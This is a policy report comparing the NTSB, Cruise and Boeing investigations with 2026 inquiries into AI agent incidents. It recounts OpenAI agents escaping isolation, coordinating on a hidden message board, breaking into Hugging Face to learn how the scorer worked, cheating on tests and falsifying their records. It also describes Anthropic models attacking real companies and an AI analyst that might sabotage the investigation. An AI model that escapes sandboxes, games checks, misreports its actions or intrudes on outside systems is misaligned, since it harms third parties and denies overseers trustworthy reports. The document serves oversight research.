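Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from courts and opponents. It protects the communications but not the underlying facts. In a lawsuit, the injured woman's lawyers could have demanded the car's sensor data and asked an engineer what he saw that night. They generally could not have obtained Quinn Emanuel's drafts or made the engineer repeat what he told the firm in an interview.

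Legal privilege can help an investigation, since employees may speak more freely and a company may be more willing to find out what went wrong. It also lets the client decide what outsiders see. Every page of Quinn Emanuel's report was marked privileged, and Cruise had to waive the privilege to publish it.

In its covering letter, Cruise waived privilege over the report and its in-house lawyers' communications about the crash from 2 October to 3 November 2023, but kept it over communications with its outside law firms, its consultants and GM. Readers could therefore see what Cruise's own lawyers wrote to one another, but not how Quinn Emanuel's wording changed between drafts or what the lawyers discussed with GM, which the report covered in the least detail.

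Twelve days before the letter, a CPUC judge had ordered Cruise to file the report with its settlement proposal and to bring a witness who knew about it to a hearing. The letter still presented publication as the board's choice, made "in full transparency". Cruise might have published the report anyway, but it was no longer free to decide whether the regulator would see it.

Companies can also use privileged material in bargaining. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents. Courthouse News reported that officials cited the company's internal investigation and cooperation to explain the relatively light punishment. Such credit encourages companies to investigate, but it also gives them a reason to hire a firm that will help them negotiate.

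Cruise retained Exponent itself, but an AI developer could go further and have its law firm hire the engineers who read an agent's transcripts. The developer could then claim privilege over the engineers' analysis as well, and an unfavourable draft might never leave the law firm. A regulator could prevent this by requiring, before the work starts, that the engineers send their report and the instructions they were given to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

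## How US air crash investigators use the manufacturer's own experts

When an airliner crashes in the United States, engineers from the company that built it usually help investigate, even though the company may be to blame. They work under the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that the company did not choose and does not pay. Cruise also supplied staff, data and software tools to the inquiry into its robotaxi crash, but it had hired the investigators itself.

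The NTSB needs outside help because it is small. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, 2,000 of them in aviation. It can't employ a specialist in every component, so it borrows them from organisations it designates as "parties" to the investigation.

### Who may take part

The investigator-in-charge, the NTSB official who runs the case, chooses the parties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits them to organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can provide qualified technical people. After an engine failure, the parties might include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and the engine, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to be a party. The parties pay their own costs, as AIN's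 *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007) explains. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen parties.

Lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people with claims may not take part in the investigation. The guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that participants sign, also excludes most company executives and, except in extremely rare circumstances, outside consultants. An aircraft maker therefore has to send its own engineers rather than a firm like Exponent. Employees depend on the company even more than consultants do, but the NTSB wants them for their knowledge of the product and does not ask them to decide the cause of the crash.

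These rules also exclude experts working for injured people and bereaved families. The manufacturer's engineers see the wreckage within days, while an engineer hired by the families may wait months for the same facts. To limit this advantage, participants certify on the form that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, and that their company will not later claim legal privilege over anything it received through the investigation.

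### From the wreckage to the vote

Suppose a fan blade breaks inside an engine. The investigator-in-charge sets up working groups for different aspects of the accident, each led by an NTSB employee, and puts the engine maker's metallurgist in the group that examines the engine. She may not withhold anything relevant, and she must tell the group's leader what she learns before she tells her own company's coordinator.

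Before the group leaves the scene, every member reviews and signs its field notes. Any member who disagrees writes the objection into the notes. If the metallurgist signs a note that the blade had a fatigue crack, her employer will find it hard to deny the crack a year later. The group's leader then drafts a factual report and asks the members to check it, but does not need their agreement to finish it. The NTSB puts the factual reports in a public file called the docket.

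NTSB staff then work without the parties to analyse the facts and draft the report, including the probable cause, which is the agency's official explanation of the accident. Each party may submit its own proposed findings, cause and safety recommendations. Under the guidance, it should send copies to the other parties, and the NTSB adds the proposals to the public docket. If the engine maker argues that a bird broke the blade, the airline and the public can read the argument. When an AI developer comments on a draft report, outsiders usually can't see the comments or the changes that followed.

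The NTSB's five Board members then vote on the probable cause at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one political party. A party to the investigation can petition the Board to reconsider the result.

### The law behind the system

A company could agree by contract to much of this procedure, but the NTSB also relies on powers that only a law can give.

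Congress made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The FAA is part of that department, so a department investigator would sometimes have had to blame colleagues. The FAA can gather facts for an NTSB investigation, but it takes no part in determining the probable cause.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, copy records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. A company can't narrow the investigation by withholding documents, as an AI developer can when it invites an outside reviewer. A witness may bring one representative to an interview. The representative may be a lawyer but may not argue on behalf of the witness's employer.

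The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its own records until the NTSB takes custody. After that, only people authorised by the investigator-in-charge may access them, and the NTSB alone decides when and how to test them. Without these rules, a manufacturer could cut up a broken part in its own laboratory and destroy the surface where the crack began.

Companies can mark documents as trade secrets. The NTSB must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment before publishing them, but it can publish whatever it needs to support a key finding. An AI developer with a redaction right decides for itself what to withhold.

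A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must also tell the investigator-in-charge about the review and hand over the findings, identifying any privileged parts. Under this rule, Cruise would have been required from the start to give investigators the findings of Quinn Emanuel's review, whether or not it published them.

Until the NTSB releases information from an investigation, parties generally may not release it without permission, though they may tell their own staff what is needed to fix a hazard. The restriction stops a company from using its inside knowledge to promote its own explanation before anyone can check it. It also means the public hears less from the people who know most, sometimes for more than a year.

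Finally, a federal statute bars any part of the Board's report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Engineers can therefore help establish the cause without writing a document that a plaintiff will read to a jury, and the Board can choose its words without worrying about how they would be used in court. Courts can still admit the staff's factual reports, so bereaved families can use the measurements but need their own experts to argue about the cause. The protection is incomplete in practice, because lawyers on both sides can use the Board's report to decide which experts to hire and which tests to repeat.

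### Parties with a stake in the result

According to Salon (1999), defenders of the system argued that every party has a conflict of interest. An airline's engineers have good reason to notice if the manufacturer's engineers play down a design fault, and the manufacturer's engineers have good reason to notice if the airline's play down poor maintenance. These checks work less well if most of the parties would prefer the same answer. If blaming a dead pilot would clear both the airline's mechanics and the manufacturer, the pilots' union may be the only party with a reason to object.

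A party also can't expose a document that only its rival has. In July 1996 the centre fuel tank of a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded near New York, and all 230 people on board died. Boeing had studied overheating in the same tank on a military version of the 747 in 1980. The NTSB did not receive that study until June 1999, according to *Transportation Safety* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Boeing officials said that to their knowledge nobody had withheld it intentionally. The company told CBS News that the two aircraft were too different for the study to matter much, but the NTSB's chairman thought the study would have saved valuable time. Boeing may have been sincere, but it had been left to judge which of its own documents were relevant.

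In 1999 Jim Hall, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, commissioned RAND to examine the agency, at a cost of $400,000 (Aviation Week, *Safety Board 'Pushed to Breaking Point'*). In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They worried that manufacturers and airlines had more to lose than before, because crashes had become more expensive and the Board's findings mattered more in litigation.

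Lebow and colleagues wanted to keep the arrangement but bring in experts from government laboratories and universities as full members of investigations, so that the NTSB would depend less on companies that might be at fault. They also wanted better training, equipment and staffing, because staff who know too little about a system can't tell when a party's engineer is steering them. The NTSB's chairman had ordered the study, and the agency stood to gain from a finding that it needed more resources, but later figures suggest that the shortage was real. A 2007 Congressional Research Service report, *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, cites the NTSB's own estimate that its investigators went to 62 per cent of fatal air crashes in 2005, down from 75 per cent in 2001.

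Only some of the proposals took effect. By 2007 the NTSB had formal agreements with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories, but experts from these organisations still mostly played a supporting role. The NTSB had opened a training academy in 2003, but expected its staff to get 97 per cent of their 2006 training elsewhere. It still has about 400 staff. In 2017 it rewrote its investigation rules, which now list withholding information as a ground for removing a party from an investigation and require companies to share their internal reviews.

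The parties have also tried to influence the Board members directly. In November 2001 an Airbus operated by American Airlines lost its tail fin and crashed in New York. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB during the investigation, said that both companies had put intense pressure on members over the report's wording. She maintained that lobbying had caused delay but had not changed the outcome of any investigation. In this case, however, the Board reordered the causes its staff had proposed, with two members dissenting. It gave more weight to the design of Airbus's rudder controls and less to American's pilot training. The majority may have had a good reason, since the new order matched the report's new safety recommendations, but the lobbying made it harder for outsiders to trust the change. At least they could compare the staff's version with the Board's and read the dissent.

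### The Boeing 737 MAX 9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards and coming free.

A schoolteacher found the plug in his garden. NTSB specialists examined it and saw none of the damage around the bolt holes that they would have expected if the bolts had been in place. They also obtained a photograph that Boeing workers had shared in September 2023, which showed the plug back in position at Boeing's factory with bolts missing. Workers had opened the plug so that a supplier's staff could repair nearby rivets.

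The NTSB then tried to find out who had opened and closed the plug. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but the company could not find one and believed nobody had made one. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that after two months Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing said it had provided some names earlier, and it supplied the full list after the hearing. Homendy could get the names by complaining to the Senate, and could have subpoenaed them, but neither step could produce a record of the removal if nobody had made one.

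The factory's security cameras might have recorded the work, but Boeing kept footage for only 30 days. The footage had been gone for more than two months when the accident happened, so the duty to preserve evidence came too late. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it ran for so long after the aircraft landed that it recorded over the emergency. Congress later required 25-hour recorders. AI companies that delete logs after 30 days take the same risk as Boeing did with its cameras, because an agent's behaviour may cause visible harm months after the run in which the behaviour began.

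Boeing broke the rules on public statements during the investigation. On 25 June 2024 Elizabeth Lund, its senior vice president for quality, briefed reporters at the factory. In a letter to Boeing two days later, the NTSB (2024) said she had released non-public information and speculated about possible causes. The agency announced that Boeing had "blatantly violated" NTSB rules and its signed party agreement (Fortune, 2024).

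Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the investigation was producing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement*. It could no longer question other participants at a hearing in August. The NTSB also said it would report the disclosures to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already considering whether Boeing had broken an agreement that let it avoid prosecution over two earlier MAX crashes. The referral and the loss of access were probably harsher than a fine, since the largest civil penalty in the NTSB's 2022 rules was $1,850. Excluding Boeing altogether would have been harsher still, but the investigators needed its engineers.

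Boeing apologised and said it had wanted to make its responsibility for the accident clear. Even so, the briefing let Boeing give its own account of its failure before the Board had reached a view. The NTSB objected in particular that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who did the work.

In June 2025 the Board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also named the FAA's weak surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor, a finding that would have been awkward for an investigator inside the FAA. The Board reached these conclusions without the missing record because investigators had already established from the plug and the photograph that the bolts were absent.

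### Rocket companies that lead their own investigations

The United States handles most failed commercial space launches differently. The FAA, which licenses the launches, usually lets the launch company lead the investigation after a mishap. FAA staff oversee the work, review the company's report and can delay its next launch. The company's engineers therefore analyse the evidence and write the conclusion, which Boeing's engineers are not allowed to do in a crash investigation.

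GAO examined this arrangement in a December 2023 report. It counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches between 2000 and the start of 2023, and found that the FAA had let the operator lead the investigation in almost every case. The FAA argued that operators know their own vehicles best and that it lacked the resources to do the work itself. GAO found that the FAA had never properly evaluated whether relying on operators was effective, and recommended that it do so.

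The choice of who leads an investigation can affect its conclusion. In June 2015 a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carrying cargo for NASA broke apart in flight. SpaceX led the investigation, and NASA's inspector general later noted that everyone with a vote on the investigation team worked for SpaceX except one FAA official. The team concluded that a strut had most likely broken far below its rated load because of a defect in the material, which put the fault mainly with the outside supplier. NASA carried out its own review and agreed that a strut had probably failed, but it called the cause a design error by SpaceX. It found that SpaceX had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place without adequate testing and had not followed the manufacturer's advice on safety margins.

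Operator-led investigations can be quick, and a company that wants its next rocket to work has a strong reason to find the fault. That reason is weaker when the fault mainly endangers other people or would be expensive to admit. The public also learns less. When the FAA closed the investigation of SpaceX's first full Starship test flight in 2023, it announced that the company had to make 63 corrections but withheld the full report because of its proprietary and export-controlled information.

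An AI developer that investigates a break-in by its own agent has as much control over the investigation as a launch company does. The developer can usually run the agent again without an agency first accepting its report.

### The cost of copying the NTSB for AI

Parts of the party system would be easy to copy. An investigator could have the developer's engineers sign field notes but exclude them from the analysis, and could publish the findings they propose. The Hugging Face break-in would have provided rival parties, since it involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face's servers, and both companies had technical staff to offer. But an incident confined to one developer's systems might have only one party, and nobody else in the working group would have a reason to contradict it.

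The largest expense would be a permanent expert staff. Congress gave the NTSB just under $75 million in 2006, when the agency was about the size it is now. An AI body would have far fewer cases and could be much smaller. But it would have to recruit people who understand how developers train and run their most capable models, and the developers can pay them more. It could not rely on the parties for all of this knowledge. Even NASA's highly skilled engineers accepted Toyota's statement about error correction, and a less expert team would accept more of what a company told it.

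An AI investigator would also need a statute, so advocates of a federal AI incident investigator have to persuade legislators as well as developers. A contract can bind a developer that signs it, but the developer can refuse to sign another. A contract also can't compel a cloud company to produce its records or stop a court from admitting the investigator's report as evidence.

Evidence is the hardest part of the NTSB's system to reproduce for AI incidents. The NTSB can lock away a door plug in its laboratory, and the metal will keep the marks the accident left. A transcript is only a file on the developer's computers, and rerunning the agent takes the developer's model and a lot of computing power. In the Boeing case, the metal made up for a missing record, but if a developer has deleted the transcript of an agent's run, there may be nothing comparable to examine.

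## METR's investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to read transcripts from a serious AI incident. It set the dates they could examine and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI arranged the review voluntarily, without an order from a court or agency.

### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet, but they got around both restrictions and began exchanging messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used one improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

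According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later.

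About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

### What the investigators agreed to

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. By comparison, NASA's software team had four months with Toyota's code, and Barr had more than 20 months.

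METR's investigators took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence. OpenAI controlled how fast they could work by capping their use of the models, first at 40 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), then at 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Under the first cap, the final round of analysis could have taken up to ten times as long.

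The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before for all such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

That question let the investigators look for a cause in the test, but the agreement kept them from looking for one in the model's training. They concluded that ExploitGym had contributed. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this conclusion. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the problems that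 agents discussed on the board were among those 198. But an agent can fail at a task without breaking into systems outside the test, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI discussed training in its own report, but no outsider checked that part.

OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that agents used for messages on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. However, almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July and no messages from that period.

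OpenAI told the investigators that it had switched to a fresh copy of the messaging service on 6 July, which erased the earlier board. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the new service started empty and a copy of the old one survived. In that case, OpenAI may still have had messages from the days before the attack that the investigators never saw.

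### What OpenAI examined without them

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's, 26 August. It covered several subjects that the agreement had put out of scope:

| Out of scope for METR | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|
| Events before 26 June | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May. Around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed some of this, along with forbidden internet access. |
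| Events after 13 July | On 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. |
| Causes in training | Training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their computing environment, and both habits grew. |
| Safeguards | The protections on OpenAI's products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. |
| Planned fixes | The monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. |

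The investigators also could not assess the extent of the security breach or how OpenAI handled it. They could not investigate whether the agents had attacked other targets for unrelated reasons, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Despite the narrow scope, OpenAI disclosed some embarrassing facts. It said that on 27 June its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, and that the on-call response staff had advised that there was no need to stop the test. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so readers can probably rely on it without an outside check.

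The claims about safeguards and fixes are different, because they reassure customers and OpenAI tested them itself. OpenAI wrote that it had used hindsight to make its reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If it adjusted its monitoring in the same way, the monitoring would catch this incident, but that would be little evidence that it would catch the next one. An outside investigator could have tested the monitoring on incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve it.

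OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but its report did not list those findings. CrowdStrike's experts were among those retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, so OpenAI may be able to claim legal privilege over CrowdStrike's analysis, and outsiders may never see it.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had assembled these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a search finds agents that took part in the attack but can miss others that planned it or worked on something related.

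The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the narrower option, saying that it would need much more time to assemble everything. During the second visit the investigators sampled messages from the board and found that most of the agents that wrote them were missing from the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

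They disclosed this gap in their second draft. OpenAI then invited them back to see 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. They already had some of these, and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated held a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Their freedom to publish the limits of their evidence probably helped, because without the extra transcripts OpenAI would have had to release a report based on less than a third of the evidence.

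The fuller set changed the investigators' understanding of the incident. According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, they learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their records and that one agent had organised much of the cheating. They also learned only then how the agents had divided their work into projects. They did not understand many of these points reasonably well until the last day of the visit. The name "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to an agent, usually the one that had organised hundreds of others, but the investigators had earlier taken it for a stage of some project.

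The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, with false entries in the record of what the agent had done. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had found none of the false entries. If the investigators had published after their second visit, their report would have overstated the transcripts' reliability.

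The investigators never got access to the research model behind most of the attack. METR had wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, but OpenAI said that it had encrypted this one and restricted even its own researchers' access. That was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could not test whether the model still cheated when given a solvable problem. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to learn how the company had compiled the data.

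Some of the evidence came from Hugging Face and was outside OpenAI's control. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had published its own post-mortem on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts showed agents losing access at about that time. Such a comparison can confirm what the agents did to the victim's computers, but the victim has no record of why they did it.

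### An analyst from among the attackers

The investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average were 3 million, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 195,000 hours, or almost a century of full-time work.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Sol picked out the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance. Other Sol agents then studied the results and wrote reports, and the investigators checked what they could. The Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators had time to absorb. For three of the twelve searches,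 including one for attempts to evade security checks, the investigators wrote that they had not had time to read and use much of the analysis from the full set of transcripts.

They found several errors. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed those falsified by the agent that had started the message board. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

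Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the attacker had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. The investigators saw no sign that either Sol agent had lied. The effect on the findings resembles the allegiance effect in human experts, although Sol was not working for the attackers.

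Sol had also helped carry out the attack. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have protected it if Sol had deliberately misled investigators, and that reading about agents working together might have made Sol more inclined to do the same. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage. That is a reasonable judgment about this model, but the remaining risk weakens some findings more than others. The finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depends on Sol noticing and reporting such reasoning, so a lenient or dishonest Sol would have produced the same result. A count of messages on the board depends far less on Sol's judgment.

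Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argued that the investigation had tested the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and that the idea fell short. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and thought that the difficulty of understanding such incidents was growing faster than AI's ability to help. But the investigators also wrote that they could not have done a similar job in the time without AI. A developer willing to let another company's model read its transcripts could reduce the conflict of interest by letting investigators repeat important searches with that model. If two unrelated models both found little reasoning about hiding from humans, the finding would be stronger, although both might still miss the same things.

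### Two accounts of the motive

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to ExploitGym, but the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of finding one another. OpenAI had not set up any such transcript check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

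OpenAI's report still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR's data make both accounts plausible. Sol examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. METR's version is probably closer to the truth, but the evidence supports no stronger claim than that the agents were "mainly" interested in the scorer.

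The difference affects the remedy. If agents attack only to get the answers, a developer can guard the answers better. But if they already have the answers and attack another company to make their cheating look honest, they will try to get around any check they believe exists.

The two reports also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements are true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log, but OpenAI's is wrong if they read the same transcripts. The investigators could not determine which was the case, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and the agreement did not let them verify it, although OpenAI had read several drafts of theirs. If both sides had exchanged findings,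 as the parties to an air crash investigation do, they might have caught the conflict before publication.

METR's report gave more detail than OpenAI's about the prompt given to the agents, which Forlini criticised OpenAI for leaving out. METR did not print the prompt either, but reported that it told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. So the agents had not simply misunderstood a vague task. METR found that many of them recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

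### Redactions and good relations

The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention the removal, they could have changed that statement, and readers would at least have known that something was missing.

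Many redactions concerned trade secrets. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and some figures, such as exact quantities of data. The investigators marked phrases they were unsure about, but readers cannot check the paraphrases against the original quotations.

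OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. It sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the investigators made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of these changes may have improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the investigators did. The published report does not show which changes came from OpenAI, so outside readers cannot tell whether those changes corrected errors or softened criticism.

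METR admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging future invitations had influenced its judgment calls, explaining that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators nevertheless stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions in scope.

Both statements can be true, because an investigator can report every fact correctly and still move a criticism to an appendix or drop a disputed quotation. The assurance covers the conclusions but not these choices, which affect what a busy reader remembers. It also covers only the pressure that the investigators noticed, and the allegiance effect can bias an expert who doesn't notice it.

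Unlike a consultant who wants more fees, the investigators wanted to protect future access because they believed that outside investigations make AI safer. Softening a sentence could therefore seem like a public service, and that pressure is harder to resist because giving in to it does not feel dishonest. More work with OpenAI was also a real prospect, since METR later reported on a three-week test of the company's internal monitoring by one of METR's own employees and one of Redwood's.

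The published report suggests that the investigators did not give in often. It states prominently that agents falsified records, explains how the investigators' methods could have misled them, and discloses what OpenAI kept out of scope. It also calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" in its introduction and a strong one in the footnote. The investigators might have used the same words if they had never needed OpenAI again, but a reader who knows about the footnote can't be sure. Dated drafts, of the kind accredited inspectors must keep, would help if someone outside both organisations held them.

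### Criticism and defence

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) gave OpenAI credit for inviting respected researchers and accepted that it could have had legitimate reasons for limiting their work. But they objected that the company that had built the model and let it escape also decided who investigated and what they saw. Cotra, one of the investigators, similarly said in public that nobody should have to rely on companies to invite outsiders or share data voluntarily.

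Online commenters were harsher. Some thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. One argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and cut off future access. Other industries have used the word loosely too, as Toyota did when it described Exponent's study as independent. The objection to OpenAI's power over the text is still sound.

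Another commenter thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that agents had been coordinating before the period they could study. Withdrawal would have embarrassed OpenAI and might have gotten the investigators more data. It might also have left the public with only OpenAI's version, in which the agents were trying to get answers and the tampering had not affected the logs that mattered. By staying and describing the gaps, the investigators got much of what they needed about the week of the attack, but they never obtained the earlier messages.

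Blumenthal (2026) raised the complaint about scope in a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents, which had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, much of this activity took place before the dates OpenAI chose, and even a perfect investigation of those dates could have missed it.

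In his letter, Blumenthal misread one of METR's findings. He wrote that agents had planned to sacrifice themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort from detection. METR had described agents that risked failing their own tasks to find out how the scorer worked, and had found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people. A senator who could question the investigators under oath could clear up this kind of mistake quickly. METR's president, Chris Painter, did give the Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September.

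The results of the arrangement are the best argument for it. OpenAI let outside investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and supplied more when they showed that the first set was inadequate. As a result, the public got a different account of the agents' motive, evidence that some transcripts contained false entries, and a detailed description of how hundreds of agents had organised themselves. Exponent's work for Toyota gave outsiders much less information to examine and dispute.

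The next investigation may have poorer evidence, even on the same terms. METR based its findings about motive on reasoning that the agents had written in more or less ordinary language. Blumenthal's letter noted that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, released a week after the two reports, as "less monitorable". It also cited a post in which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood warned that technical changes in the new model could make such investigations harder. Greenblatt expects that future models may do most or all of their reasoning in internal calculations that people cannot read. An investigator with every transcript could then still be unable to tell why an agent attacked.

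## Anthropic's incidents and the terms given to outside assessors

Anthropic's AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers, and the company examined the incidents itself before bringing in METR. On 30 July 2026 it reported three intrusions by its Claude models and described them as closer to operational failures. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth and judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that both the models' own inclinations and the test equipment were at fault.

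### Four intrusions during tests

All four intrusions happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret piece of text from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

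Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which opened an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and broke into other organisations' systems.

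### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic had relied heavily on what the models wrote while they worked. The models regularly described the internet as a simulation, so the company inferred that they had attacked real targets by mistake. It therefore put most of the blame on the faulty configuration, much as SpaceX, investigating the loss of its own Falcon 9, had blamed a supplier's strut. Still, this was a natural first reading of the transcripts, and an outsider in the same hurry might have reached it too.

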